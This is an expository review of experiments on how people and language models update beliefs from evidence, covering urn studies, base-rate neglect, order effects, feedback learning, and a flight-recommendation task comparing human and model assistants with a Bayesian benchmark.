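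Ba and colleagues think people go wrong in two stages. They first give too much attention to whichever hypothesis is most typical of the evidence, in this case the best asset. They then calculate imprecisely, which makes them respond less to the evidence. With two hypotheses, the imprecision usually has the larger effect and people infer too little, but with more hypotheses, the misplaced attention has the larger effect and they infer too much.

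Extra hypotheses also make the evidence weaker. In the example, one rise should move the expected chance of another rise from 50% to 58% with two types of asset, but only to 54% with five. Noisy perception of strength might therefore account for some of the overinference. People's beliefs about individual bags help to separate this explanation from misplaced attention. Noise alone would lead people to give too little probability to the bag most typical of the evidence and too much to the least typical one, while misplaced attention alone would do the reverse. The answers matched a combination of the two, but neither alone. Ba and colleagues also scored each account by how much of the predictable variation in beliefs it captured, on a scale where Bayes' rule scores 0 and capturing all of the variation scores 1. Noise alone scored 1.00 in simple problems and 0.36 in complex ones, while the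 two-stage model scored 1.00 and 0.92.

They also manipulated attention directly. Reducing participants' capacity to attend made overreaction worse. In a five-bag version where attention no longer went to the most typical bag, people underreacted on average, so having more hypotheses doesn't guarantee overinference.

Even with the same evidence and hypotheses, the direction of people's error can depend on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), in *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, compared judgements about a hidden state with forecasts of an outcome. Participants learned about a firm that was either good or bad. Its monthly share-price growth varied randomly around an average of 100 if it was good and 0 if it was bad. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave the probability that the firm was good and, in a separate part of the experiment, forecast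 the next month's growth.

The two tasks should have produced equivalent answers, because the expected outcome was 100 for a good firm and 0 for a bad one. Someone who thinks a firm has a 57% chance of being good should forecast 0.57 × 100 + 0.43 × 0 = 57. But in the inference task, 61% of answers moved too little and 24% too much, while in the forecasting task, 40% moved too little and 54% too much.

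Much of the gap came from a few shortcuts. In one of the study's settings, good and bad firms are equally common and monthly growth has a standard deviation of 100. Growth of 80 makes a good firm 1.35 times as likely as a bad one, so the correct answers are a 57% probability that the firm is good and a forecast of 57. Fan and colleagues found that people didn't revise at all in 30% of inference answers, which in this example means staying at 50%, and in 22% of forecasts. In another 20% of forecasts, people treated the more likely type of firm as certain, which here means forecasting 100, and in 12% they repeated the latest figure, here 80.

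The gap seems to depend on which number on the screen looks like a plausible answer to the question. The growth figures of 100 and 80 look like possible growth forecasts, but not like probabilities. In an earlier version of the paper by Fan and colleagues, rewording the forecasting question to reduce this resemblance made the gap disappear. Difficulty with the extra arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause, since participants could do that step when it came up separately, and showing them their own inference answers while they made the forecasts hardly changed the gap.

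### Four explanations

For simple problems, the explanation with the most direct support is that people perceive the strength of evidence noisily. If it is right, people with less precise estimates should make larger errors of both kinds. Augenblick and colleagues did not measure precision directly, but their indirect measures fit this prediction. Both errors were larger among participants whose weights varied more from question to question, among those who did worse on a short reasoning test, and in earlier rounds. An earlier version of their paper also reports a test with uneven decks, which separate the strength of the evidence from the probabilities used to describe it. The results suggest that people misjudge the strength. But noise in judging strength can't explain why the same growth figure leads to underreaction in one question and overreaction in another.

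Neglecting some features of the problem can explain both errors. A person who looks only at the prior won't revise, and one who looks only at the latest figure will repeat it. If neglect is the cause, answers should bunch at a few values and shift when irrelevant wording makes a different feature stand out. Kwon, Shleifer and colleagues (2025) report both patterns in standard statistical problems. The shortcuts in the forecasting experiment also produced bunched answers, but answers in the card experiment were spread smoothly, perhaps because the awkward deck sizes left participants with no convenient number to adopt.

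The two explanations are compatible, since Augenblick and colleagues show that inattention can cause the noise. In one version of their model, a person who takes in three of four equally important components of the evidence has a β of 0.75. But *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (2026) derives a result that the simpler noise model rules out. When people neglect several features at once, insensitivity to one can make them too sensitive to another, and they may overreact to both weak and strong evidence. A test that varies only the strength of the evidence would miss this.

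A third explanation is that people judge probabilities from a few mental samples. Sanborn and Chater (2016), in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities*, propose that the mind draws examples from memory or imagination instead of calculating probabilities. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, add that people adjust their estimates towards 50% to allow for having so few examples. Suppose someone imagines ten days like today, and eight are wet. Adding one imaginary wet day and one dry day changes the estimate from 80% to 9 out of 12, or 75%. On this account, a person's answer should vary from one occasion to the next, and the average answer should be too close to 50% however strong the evidence is.

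The card experiment is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this idea. The average answer to weak cards was too far from 50%, and sampling should have led many people to revise in the wrong direction. With the 177-spade deck, someone who drew nine examples at the correct rate of 52.5% would find a majority for the wrong deck about 44% of the time. But almost everyone revised in the right direction, and when the two decks were identical, 96% answered exactly 50%. Participants could see from the decks which one the card favored, though, so they didn't need to sample to know which way to revise. The theory may fit better for questions such as the chance of rain, where people have to supply the examples themselves.

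Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that people use rough methods because thinking takes time and effort, and that they choose the methods that best balance this effort against accuracy. Their account differs from others in predicting that errors should shrink when accuracy is better rewarded or thinking becomes easier. The card experiment gave participants little reason to think hard. Five of the 500 won a bonus of either $10 or $100, so perfect answers were worth at most 90 cents on average.

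The evidence on how payment affects people's inferences is mixed. People in Benjamin's paid experiments may have put their extra effort into the evidence and given less attention to the prior, but that explanation was proposed after the results were known. Both errors also persist in betting and options markets, where the stakes are much larger. A better test would vary the payment within the card experiment and check whether overinference from weak evidence and underinference from strong evidence shrink together.

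For problems with stated probabilities, noise and selective attention together currently explain the most about these errors. Limited effort may cause both the noise and the selective attention, so it is less of a competing explanation than sampling is.

### Choosing test items for a baseline

A single average can hide both errors. Suppose half of a test's items justify an answer of 55% and the other half an answer of 95%. The curve from the first card experiment gives people a c of 1.29 on the weak items and 0.68 on the strong ones. Their average would be 0.99, which looks almost perfectly Bayesian. An AI model with a c of 1 throughout would seem to match them, even though its answers would differ from theirs on every item. If the test had only the strong items, the same people would clearly appear to underinfer.

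A human baseline therefore needs items that cover the range of evidence the assistant will meet, with results reported separately for each level of strength. People and models should also get the same mix of items. If people adjust their answers towards the typical strength of the evidence they see, adding many strong items could change their answers to the weak ones.

The number of hypotheses and the form of the question should also match the assistant's task. In the flight exercise, the assistant must consider 624 possible reward functions and predict a choice, so results from two urns can't show whether people in that role will infer too much or too little. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) finds that the beliefs people report depend partly on a default created by the method of asking, even though the default carries no information. Researchers who change the answer format between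 the human test and the model test could mistake that effect for a difference in reasoning.

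## Updating round after round, with and without feedback

In many urn experiments, people see the chips one at a time and give a new probability after each. In later rounds, their prior reflects all the earlier evidence, so people who misweigh the prior also misweigh that evidence.

Benjamin combines eight papers that estimated Grether's two weights from such sequences. The papers related the odds people stated in each round to the new evidence and to the odds they had stated one round earlier. The average weight on the evidence, c, was 0.53, and the average weight on the prior, d, was 0.88. Estimates of c ranged from 0.25 to 1.23, and estimates of d ranged from 0.51 to 1.88.

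A d of 0.88 is much closer to 1 than the 0.60 for people who saw the whole sample at once, but it applies again in every round. A chip has a weight of c when it is drawn, c × d after the next chip, and c × d² after the one after that. With the average estimates, the first of three chips ends up with a weight of 0.41, the second 0.47 and the third 0.53.

Suppose the three chips come from Edwards's 70–30 urns, with even priors. Under Bayes' rule, each red chip raises the logarithm of the odds by 0.85 and each blue chip lowers it by the same amount. After red, red and blue, the person's total is (0.41 + 0.47 − 0.53) × 0.85, or 0.30. That corresponds to odds of 1.35 to 1, or a probability of 57%.

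| Chips in order | Bayes' rule | Person with c = 0.53 and d = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| red, red, red | 93% | 77% |
| red, red, blue | 70% | 57% |
| red, blue, red | 70% | 60% |
| blue, red, red | 70% | 62% |

The person's answer to the mixed sequences is highest when the blue chip came first and has had the most time to fade.

Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) follow this process over long sequences in *Base-Rate Neglect*. Old evidence fades exponentially, so a belief depends on the equivalent of a limited number of observations and never settles. With the average estimates, even an endless run of red chips would count as only 0.53/(1 − 0.88), or 4.4 chips. The person's belief would level off just below 98%, which a Bayesian passes at the fifth red chip.

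Weak supporting evidence can lower a strong belief. Someone who is 95% sure that an urn is 60% red rather than 40% red, and then draws a red chip from it, should move to 97%, but with these weights would drop to 94%. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin know of only two experiments that could reveal this effect, and both support it.

These calculations assume that people start each round from their last answer. They might instead return to the original prior and reconsider all the chips together, in which case nothing would fade. Two experiments found that grouping the same chips differently changed people's final beliefs, which shouldn't happen if people reconsider everything. Benjamin tentatively concludes that people do update from their last answer. But in an experiment on gradual inference, Sarnoff finds that participants process the evidence in aggregate, so the question is still open.

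### Whether early or late evidence counts more

Fading predicts a recency effect, in which the latest evidence has the most influence. Benjamin cites five experiments that found this effect. Four others found a primacy effect, in which the earliest evidence had more influence than evidence in the middle. Both effects can occur in the same sequence, but the usual experiment compares a sequence with its reverse, so it can show only which effect is larger.

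The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the best-known account of these effects, the belief-adjustment model, in 1992. A person holds a belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it for each new item, which has a strength s, also between 0 and 1:

evidence in favour: new belief = old belief + β × s × (1 − old belief)

evidence against: new belief = old belief − α × s × old belief

Here β is the person's sensitivity to evidence for a belief, and α is their sensitivity to evidence against it. The last term in each line produces a contrast effect, in which negative information reduces a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive information increases a strong belief less than a weak one (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

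If both sensitivities are 1 and the starting belief is 50%, a favourable item with a strength of 0.4 raises the belief to 70%, the correct Bayesian update after drawing one red chip from a 70–30 urn. An equally strong unfavourable item then lowers it to 42%. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. A Bayesian would return to 50% in either order, but the model gives more weight to the last item, so it predicts recency when the evidence is mixed.

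When all the evidence points the same way, the model predicts no order effect. Favourable items with strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 remove 20% and 40% of the remaining doubt, so the belief ends at 76% in either order. Base-rate neglect predicts that the later item still counts more, but the difference would be hard to detect. With the average c and d, a weak red chip (from a 60–40 urn) and a strong one (from an 80–20 urn) lead to a belief of 72% if the strong one comes last and 70% if it comes first.

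Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions also depend on when people answer. If people answer only once, at the end of a short, simple series, the model predicts primacy, because they form an impression from the first item and then adjust it once for all the rest. Long series also favour primacy, because people become less sensitive to new items as they tire. Asking for a belief after every round could therefore produce a different order effect from asking only at the end.

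*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed the prediction that people give more weight to later items when the evidence is mixed. This recency effect was larger when the items differed more in value, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification signal. They learned the right answer after every trial, but the order of the two clues still affected their beliefs.

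### Two hundred rounds of the same problem

In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested whether base-rate neglect persists despite long experience. They gave 128 students in California the same problem 200 times each. Of 100 projects, 15 are successes and 85 are failures. A computer picks one at random and runs a test that is right 80% of the time. The students stated the chance that the project was a success if the test was positive, and if it was negative.

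These are the numbers from the cab problem. On average, 12 of the successes and 17 of the failures would test positive, so the correct probability of success is 12/29, or 41%, after a positive test and 4% after a negative one.

Half of the students knew the odds, while the others knew only that some projects were successes and that the test was reliable to some unstated degree, so they had to learn from results. After every round, both groups saw the test result and whether the project was a success, along with a list of all earlier rounds. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $25.

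In the first round, 56% of the students who knew the odds answered 80% and 20%, which ignores the prior completely. Fewer than 5% gave the Bayesian answers.

| Average belief after a positive test (Bayes' rule: 41%) | Round 1 | Round 100 | Round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew the odds | 64% | 53% | 54% |
| Students who did not | 60% | 47% | 46% |

Students who knew the odds closed 10 points of the 23-point gap between their first answer and the correct one, while those who didn't closed 14 of 19. The groups differed by a similar amount after a negative test, averaging 16% and 11% at round 100. Neither group's answers changed much over the second hundred rounds.

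The average of 54% again combines students who answered very differently. By the end, about a third of the students who knew the odds were still within ten points of the answers that ignore the prior, and slightly more than a third were within ten points of the frequencies they had observed. Students who knew the odds but had not completely ignored the prior in round 1 finished about where the other group did. Knowing the odds therefore seems to have hindered learning mainly by leading many students to ignore the prior.

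That mistake is hard to notice from single results. A student who believes that 80% of projects with positive tests succeed expects one in five to fail, so no single failure contradicts the belief. The student would have to count the results to discover that about 59% of these projects fail, and someone who feels sure of the answer has little reason to count.

Further versions of the experiment support this explanation. In one, the computer told students after round 1 that their answers were wrong, without giving the right ones. Their average belief after a positive test fell to 43% by round 200, and those who had ignored the prior learned about as well as the rest, so they were evidently able to learn from the results. The message both shook their confidence and ruled out their first answer, but they still had to find a better one themselves.

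Another version let students lock in their answers at any point, although doing so did not let them leave early. Among those who knew the odds, only half chose to see more than 20 rounds of feedback and 4% chose to see all 200, compared with 94% and 31% of the other group. Students who had not ignored the prior locked in at least as early as those who had, so locking in early isn't a clear sign of misplaced confidence. Some of them may have needed less feedback.

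In a third version, the computer kept a running table of the results and showed the share of successes after each kind of test. The final averages were 44% for students who knew the odds and 41% for those who didn't. Even so, 8% of the students who knew the odds ignored the prior in both the first and the last round.

To separate confidence from inattention, Esponda and colleagues treat a student's first answer as if it came from η imagined observations, and assume that only a fraction σ of the n real ones registers:

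belief = (η × first answer + σ × n × observed frequency) / (η + σ × n)

For beliefs after a positive test, the estimate of η is 4.2 for students who knew the odds and 2.2 for those who didn't. These estimates come from the versions with the table and assume that students paid full attention there. The corresponding estimates of σ in the original experiment are 0.10 and 0.18. Students saw about 59 positive tests in 200 rounds, so a σ of 0.10 means that those who knew the odds learned as if they had seen only six.

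The formula predicts a final belief of about 51% for students who knew the odds and 44% for the others. If the students who knew the odds had been as attentive as the others, the formula would predict about 48% for them, so inattention accounts for roughly half of the predicted gap. Most of the rest comes from confidence in the first answer. The actual gap was slightly larger, at 54% against 46%.

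Students who knew the odds did learn something about the prior. At the end of the main experiment, after both groups had seen summaries of their results, everyone received a new problem stating that 95% of projects were successes and the test was 85% reliable. Students who had known the odds all along were less likely to ignore the prior completely (25% compared with 47%), but after a negative test they put the chance of success at only 41% on average, when the correct answer was 77%.

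Esponda and colleagues also tested people online on a voting problem, with 130 in each group. A participant and a computer vote between a safe payment of $6 and a gamble that pays $10 or nothing. The gamble goes ahead only if both vote for it, and the computer votes for it only when it will pay $10. Voting for the gamble therefore never pays less than $6, but many people see it as an ordinary choice between a safe option and a risky one. By the last of 99 rounds, 57% of those who knew the payments and rules voted for the gamble, compared with 75% of those who didn't.

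When a more complicated description hid the apparent choice between safety and risk, people were less confident in their first answers, and the final shares were 70% and 73%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This is good evidence that stating the odds does harm when it makes a wrong answer look obvious, and that people who know they are confused remain open to correction.

### Learning how far to trust an AI system

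Users of an AI system face a similar problem when they judge its reliability from answers that are each right or wrong. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues that produced the update slope of 0.52, 240 US adults completed ten rounds of each of three tasks. A scripted system was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about images. Participants saw the correct answer after every round.

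Separate estimates for the three tasks showed the same underreaction, but the effect of beliefs on behaviour varied more between tasks. Participants who trusted the system more were more likely to let it answer for them. This link was strongest for grammar and weakest for images, where people already delegated often.

Beliefs also seemed to carry over between tasks. Participants who ended one task with a belief ten points higher began the next about three points higher. But this could reflect stable differences between people, since someone who is optimistic about AI will give high estimates in every task. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points and was indistinguishable from zero. That comparison probably understates the carry-over, because a high opening belief in the second task also tends to raise that task's final belief.

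Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would start fresh with each task. This seems too strict because the same system did all three tasks. A user who sees it fail at one task can reasonably expect less of it on another, unless they know that the two abilities are unrelated.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67% of the 7,200 reported beliefs did not change after feedback. The overall slope was 0.49, but among reports that did change it was 0.95. The average participant's apparent caution therefore comes largely from mixing many unchanged reports with fewer, larger revisions. Benjamin describes a similar pattern in several urn-type experiments, where between a third and a half of participants did not update after new evidence.

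The reanalysis includes the caveat that the slope of 0.95 doesn't mean people are nearly Bayesian once they pay attention. Suppose Bayes' rule calls for four steps of 5 points, and a user's private belief moves by 2.5 points each time. If the user changes the reported number only once the belief has moved by 10 points, the reported number will stay the same for three rounds and then jump by 10. If we look only at the jump, the user seems to have moved twice as far as Bayes' rule requires, although the total movement is half of what it should be.

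Participants who never changed a report were off by 30 points on average at the end of a task, compared with 21 points for everyone else, so accurate starting beliefs alone don't explain the lack of change. The kind of task did not predict who would never change a report, and neither did AI literacy or general trust in automation. In individual rounds, a surprising result made a change more likely, and the kind of task also made some difference. The data can't show whether an unchanged number reflects an unchanged belief or a small revision that the person didn't report.

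### When repetition helps

The type of feedback seems to matter more than the number of rounds. In one urn experiment that Benjamin describes, participants found out which urn was correct after each of 200 trials but showed no detectable learning, except possibly at the start. Such feedback is hard to learn from because a well-judged estimate of 80% will look wrong one time in five.

Feedback on the correct probability can work much faster, but the improvement may not carry over to new kinds of problems. In a 1975 experiment, feedback eliminated underinference over 60 problems, with nearly all of the improvement in the first ten. The participants then overinferred on a new kind of problem that untrained people usually get right. They had apparently learned to give more extreme numbers without getting better at judging evidence. Lasting improvement may take much more work. Students in a 1969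 study came much closer to Bayes' rule after 114 hours of lectures, demonstrations and practice with probabilities.

Seeing the evidence and the outcomes together also helps. In the *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel describe a 1982 experiment in which people used the base rate after seeing how it related to the diagnostic information across many cases. People who saw only how common each outcome was, and read about how reliable the information was, did not combine the two successfully.

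Repetition therefore helps most when people know they don't have the answer and can see the accumulated results without counting them. It helps least when a wrong answer seems obvious and each new result is compatible with it. In the five-round flight task, people begin without stated odds, which should keep them open to feedback. But five rounds give them little time to learn, so their scores can't show how well they would do after a hundred.

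## People in the assistant's role: guessing a traveller's preferences

In the flight experiment, Qiu and colleagues had people and language models act as assistants to simulated travellers. Unlike participants in an urn experiment, these assistants had to work out for themselves how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one hypothesis over another.

### How the simulated travellers choose

Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The assistant reads these as ordinary text, but the simulation stores each one as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 is the earliest, shortest, most direct or cheapest. A traveller's reward function gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A price weight of −1 means the traveller strongly prefers cheap flights, and a weight of 1 means they strongly prefer expensive ones. The traveller multiplies each feature by its weight,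 adds up the results and chooses the flight with the highest total.

Four features, each with five possible weights, make 625 reward functions. Qiu and colleagues excluded the one in which the traveller has no preferences, leaving 624. All of them are equally common, so as many travellers prefer expensive flights as prefer cheap ones.

In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights. The traveller then confirms the recommendation or names the flight they preferred.

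Bayes' rule is simple here because the travellers never make mistakes. Ties aside, the likelihood is 1 if a reward function would have led to the observed choice and 0 if it would not. The Bayesian Assistant rules out every reward function that would have led to a different flight, and the rest remain equally probable. It then averages the weights of the remaining functions and recommends the flight with the highest total under those averages, which is also the flight with the highest expected utility.

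### A miniature with eight travellers

A smaller version of the task is simple enough to work by hand. Flights have only a price and a duration, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. There are eight possible travellers, excluding the indifferent one, whose weights are both 0. The first three flights, written as (price, duration), are A (0.2, 0.9), B (0.9, 0.3) and C (0.5, 0.8). The next three are D (0.3, 0.8), E (0.4, 0.2) and F (0.9, 0.5).

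| Price weight | Duration weight | Choice from A, B and C | Choice from D, E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | A | E |
| −1 | 0 | A | D |
| −1 | 1 | A | D |
| 0 | 1 | A | D |
| 0 | −1 | B | E |
| 1 | −1 | B | F |
| 1 | 0 | B | F |
| 1 | 1 | C | F |

Before the first choice, the eight travellers' weights average to zero, so every flight scores 0 and the assistant can only guess. If the traveller takes A, the cheap and slow flight, four of the eight remain possible. Their average weights are −0.75 for price and 0.25 for duration. Under those weights, D scores −0.025, E scores −0.25 and F scores −0.55, so the assistant recommends D.

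That recommendation is right for three of the four remaining candidates. If the traveller takes E instead, the assistant was wrong, but the only candidate left is the one who dislikes high prices and long flights equally, so the assistant will always be right from then on. A correct recommendation would have taught it less, because three candidates would have remained.

Even an optimal assistant makes mistakes. In the full task, it usually can't identify the traveller's reward function after five rounds, because five choices among three flights have at most 243 possible outcomes and there are 544 distinguishable reward functions. (The full set has 624, but 80 are half-strength copies of others and lead to identical choices.) The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy also depends on which flights are offered. When Qiu and colleagues selected especially informative sets, it was almost perfect after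 five rounds.

The paper describes the Bayesian Assistant's performance as the best possible from any system. This is true for expected utility but not strictly for accuracy, which is the measure the paper reports. In the miniature, half of the eight travellers would take A in the first round, so an assistant that always named A would be right 50% of the time. For the Bayesian Assistant, the first round is a three-way tie, so it is right a third of the time. Its 81% accuracy in the full task is therefore very good but may not be the highest possible.

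### The human assistants

Qiu and colleagues recruited 720 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them $12 an hour. Each person assisted one of 48 travellers, with 15 people per traveller. The researchers chose the 48 by grouping all 624 reward functions by the overall strength of their preferences and sampling from each group in proportion to its size. Participants were 37 years old on average, and all gave English as their primary language. About a third were from the United States and just under a quarter from the United Kingdom.

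Participants began by rating what they expected the traveller to like, on a scale of 1 to 5 for each feature. In every round they recommended a flight, learned the right answer and repeated the ratings. They could open a summary of the earlier rounds, so they didn't have to rely on memory. An attention check followed, in which a typical traveller chose between flights that differed in only one feature, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed it. The median session took about eight minutes and earned roughly $1.60, at an hourly rate that gave no extra reward for right answers.

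People's accuracy rose from 39% to 47%, a gain that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002). The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rose from 58% to 81%. The table adds the eight language models and lists their sizes in billions of parameters where the developers have published them. The normalised score is again 0 for guessing and 1 for the Bayesian Assistant.

| | After first round | After final round | Normalised score at the end |
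|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% | 0.18 |
| People | 39% | 47% | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% | 1 |

Only Llama 3 70B improved by more than people did. Some models that started well improved by less than the added evidence allowed. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, gained six points, but its normalised score dropped from 0.47 to 0.37 because the Bayesian Assistant gained 23 points from the same kind of information.

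The way the researchers presented the task doesn't seem to explain the smaller models' flat scores. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37% after 30 rounds. It scored 39% when told to reason step by step and 36% when the flights appeared as plain numbers instead of times and prices.

### Wrong beliefs or wrong choices

The questionnaires suggest that most of people's shortfall came from their beliefs about the traveller's preferences. Qiu and colleagues converted each participant's final ratings into weights and used the Bayesian Assistant's rule to make the recommendation. This was 45% accurate, slightly below the 47% that people achieved with their own choices, so choosing flawlessly from their stated beliefs would not have improved their accuracy.

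A questionnaire with only five answers per feature can still support that conclusion, because the Bayesian Assistant's rule needs only an average weight for each feature, and a five-point scale can record that approximately. In the miniature, rounding the averages of −0.75 and 0.25 to −1 and 0 would still lead to flight D. The larger worry is that people may not have answered carefully, since they had to rate the same four features again after every round.

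That worry has some basis, because people's own choices matched the ones derived from their ratings only 42% of the time. By comparison, two unrelated guessers who were right 47% and 45% of the time would agree in about 36% of cases, if their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. We can't tell from the experiment whether people rated carelessly, or rated sensibly and then chose by a simpler rule than adding up four weighted features.

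Several models had more obvious trouble choosing recommendations that fit their beliefs. Using their stated beliefs in the same way raised accuracy from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 42% to 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 37% to 48% for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers also gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the traveller, so it didn't have to infer anything, but its recommendations were still only 38% accurate. A model can thus score near chance on average even when its stated beliefs contain a fair amount of information about the traveller, and better inference alone would not have improved Gemma's recommendations much.

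### The cheapest flight

Qiu and colleagues report that people with little evidence tend to rely on simple rules, such as always choosing the cheapest flight. Their example is a traveller who strongly prefers early departures, weakly prefers short flights and ignores price and stops. The 15 participants' answers vary more than the claim about simple rules implies.

In the first set of flights, ten of the 15 participants correctly picked the $190 flight, which was both the cheapest and the shortest. In the second set, the traveller chose the cheapest flight, which cost $100, left at 7:36 a.m. and took 16 hours. Only five participants picked it, while six picked a $370 flight. In the third set, nine picked the cheapest flight, which cost $280 and left at 10 p.m., and six correctly picked a $370 flight that left at 6 a.m.

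If participants saw the sets in this order, the nine had some evidence for their answer. The traveller had taken the cheapest flight twice, and price is the only single feature that explains both choices. But applying the scoring rule to both sets shows that the two choices together also rule out any preference for late departures. An assistant that averaged over all the reward functions consistent with both choices would have chosen the early flight. The mistake was settling on the simplest explanation while many others were still possible.

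Favouring cheap flights is also sensible outside the experiment. Most of the 500 people who acted as users in a companion experiment said they preferred lower prices. The Bayesian Assistant's prior gives preferences for cheap and expensive flights equal probability, which is accurate only for the simulated travellers. The questionnaire showed participants that a preference for expensive flights was possible, but the published procedure doesn't mention telling them how common it was. By the standard Hullman and colleagues set for such experiments, part of the gap may therefore reflect missing information about the prior.

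In the miniature example, someone who assumes that nobody likes high prices or long flights starts with three candidates instead of eight. None of those three would choose C, so if the traveller chooses C, this person can't explain the choice.

Language models' guesses reflect similar assumptions. Van Steenkiste and Linzen cite the assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option as an example of the shortcuts models use without special training. When Qiu and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro about travellers' preferences before any interaction, its answers favoured cheaper, shorter and earlier flights. Gemma 2 9B did worse with travellers whose preferences were further from its initial assumptions, while the Bayesian Assistant did almost equally well with all travellers in this respect. Nobody has published the same analysis for the human participants, although the ratings they gave before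 the first round would make it possible.

### How far the scores can be compared

The results show people and models together, but the researchers scored them differently. After each round, they scored every model on its recommendations for 100 held-out option sets, on which it received no feedback. Each participant made one recommendation per round, from the three flights on offer, and was scored on that choice.

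People therefore probably had less evidence than the models. A participant made the fifth recommendation before receiving the fifth piece of feedback, so it could draw on only four rounds, while the models' final scores come after five. The graph of people's accuracy also runs from zero to four interactions. The label for people's first score, 39%, is ambiguous too. If it refers to their first recommendation, they had no evidence and should be compared with the Bayesian Assistant before it has seen any evidence.

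The missing round probably matters little for the final score. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, which uses the same task, reports that the Bayesian Assistant was right 81.1% of the time on the fifth choice when it used only the preceding rounds. Even if the correct benchmark for people were 77%, their normalised score would rise only from 0.29 to 0.31.

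Sampling error is a bigger problem for the ranking. With 720 choices and an accuracy of 47%, the simple standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 43% to 51%. Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy is inside this range and Gemini 1.5 Pro's is at its edge.

Even that range is too narrow, because the 720 choices are not independent. Fifteen people worked with each traveller, and the published example suggests that all 15 saw the same flights. If so, the final score comes from only 48 sets of flights, some probably much harder than others. A modest correlation of 0.1 between the results of people who saw the same set would raise the standard error to about 2.9 points. The 95% range would then be about 41% to 53%, which also includes GPT-4.1 Mini's score.

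The evidence therefore supports placing people above the smallest models and below Llama 3 70B, but it isn't enough to rank them against the three models closest to them. Qiu and colleagues' summary that people did better than small models and slightly worse than larger ones is reasonable for the extremes but fits the middle less well, since Gemma 2 27B scored only 40%.

The same reasoning applies to people's improvement over the session, because the flights in the last round may have been easier than those in the first. Qiu and colleagues note that the accuracy of people's choices didn't necessarily rise from one round to the next. However, recommendations based on their ratings became steadily more accurate on the larger held-out set, so people were learning something about the traveller.

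The questionnaire may have affected people's choices. Participants had to think about each feature separately before every new recommendation, while the models answered such questions in a side conversation that left the main one unchanged. Placing Gemma's stated beliefs in its main conversation did not help, and its accuracy was 38%. People might have benefited more from rating the features, or the repeated ratings might have tired them.

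Running the models on the same 48 travellers, with the same flights and number of completed rounds, would remove most of these differences and require no new participants.

### Teaching models with the Bayesian Assistant's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on the task through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. They created 6,240 five-round sessions, ten for each of the 624 travellers, and training took about an hour per model. In oracle teaching, the example assistant always recommends the flight that the traveller will take. In Bayesian teaching, it recommends whatever the Bayesian Assistant would, even when that is wrong.

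| Final accuracy | Before training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Bayesian teaching raised the normalised scores to between 0.73 and 0.90, although many of its example answers were wrong. The miniature example suggests why this might work. After a traveller takes A, the right answer to the second set is D for three of the remaining candidates and E for the fourth. Oracle teaching therefore shows the model both answers after identical evidence, which doesn't determine which one is right. The Bayesian Assistant always answers D, so its examples reflect only what the evidence supports.

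This does not seem to be the whole explanation. More examples should help a model average out the inconsistencies, but Qiu and colleagues found no significant improvement when they added more. They ruled out the idea that wrong answers help simply by preventing the model from memorising its examples. When they replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The Bayesian Assistant's starting assumptions mattered less than its method. Gemma still reached 66% when the Bayesian Assistant that taught it began with expectations opposite to Gemma's own.

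*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* examined how the two kinds of training changed Gemma internally. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal activity, then applied the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation rule to those beliefs. After Bayesian teaching, the resulting choices agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own choices. After oracle teaching, the figures were 78% and 69%, which means Gemma had information that it didn't fully use. Bayesian teaching gave it better beliefs and nearly closed this gap, so most of its remaining disagreement with the Bayesian Assistant came from errors in the beliefs or in the probes' reading of them.

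The same work tested for order effects by shuffling the first four rounds, which did not significantly change either trained model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant. People often give more weight to the latest evidence in other tasks, but no one has used the flight experiment to test whether human assistants do so.

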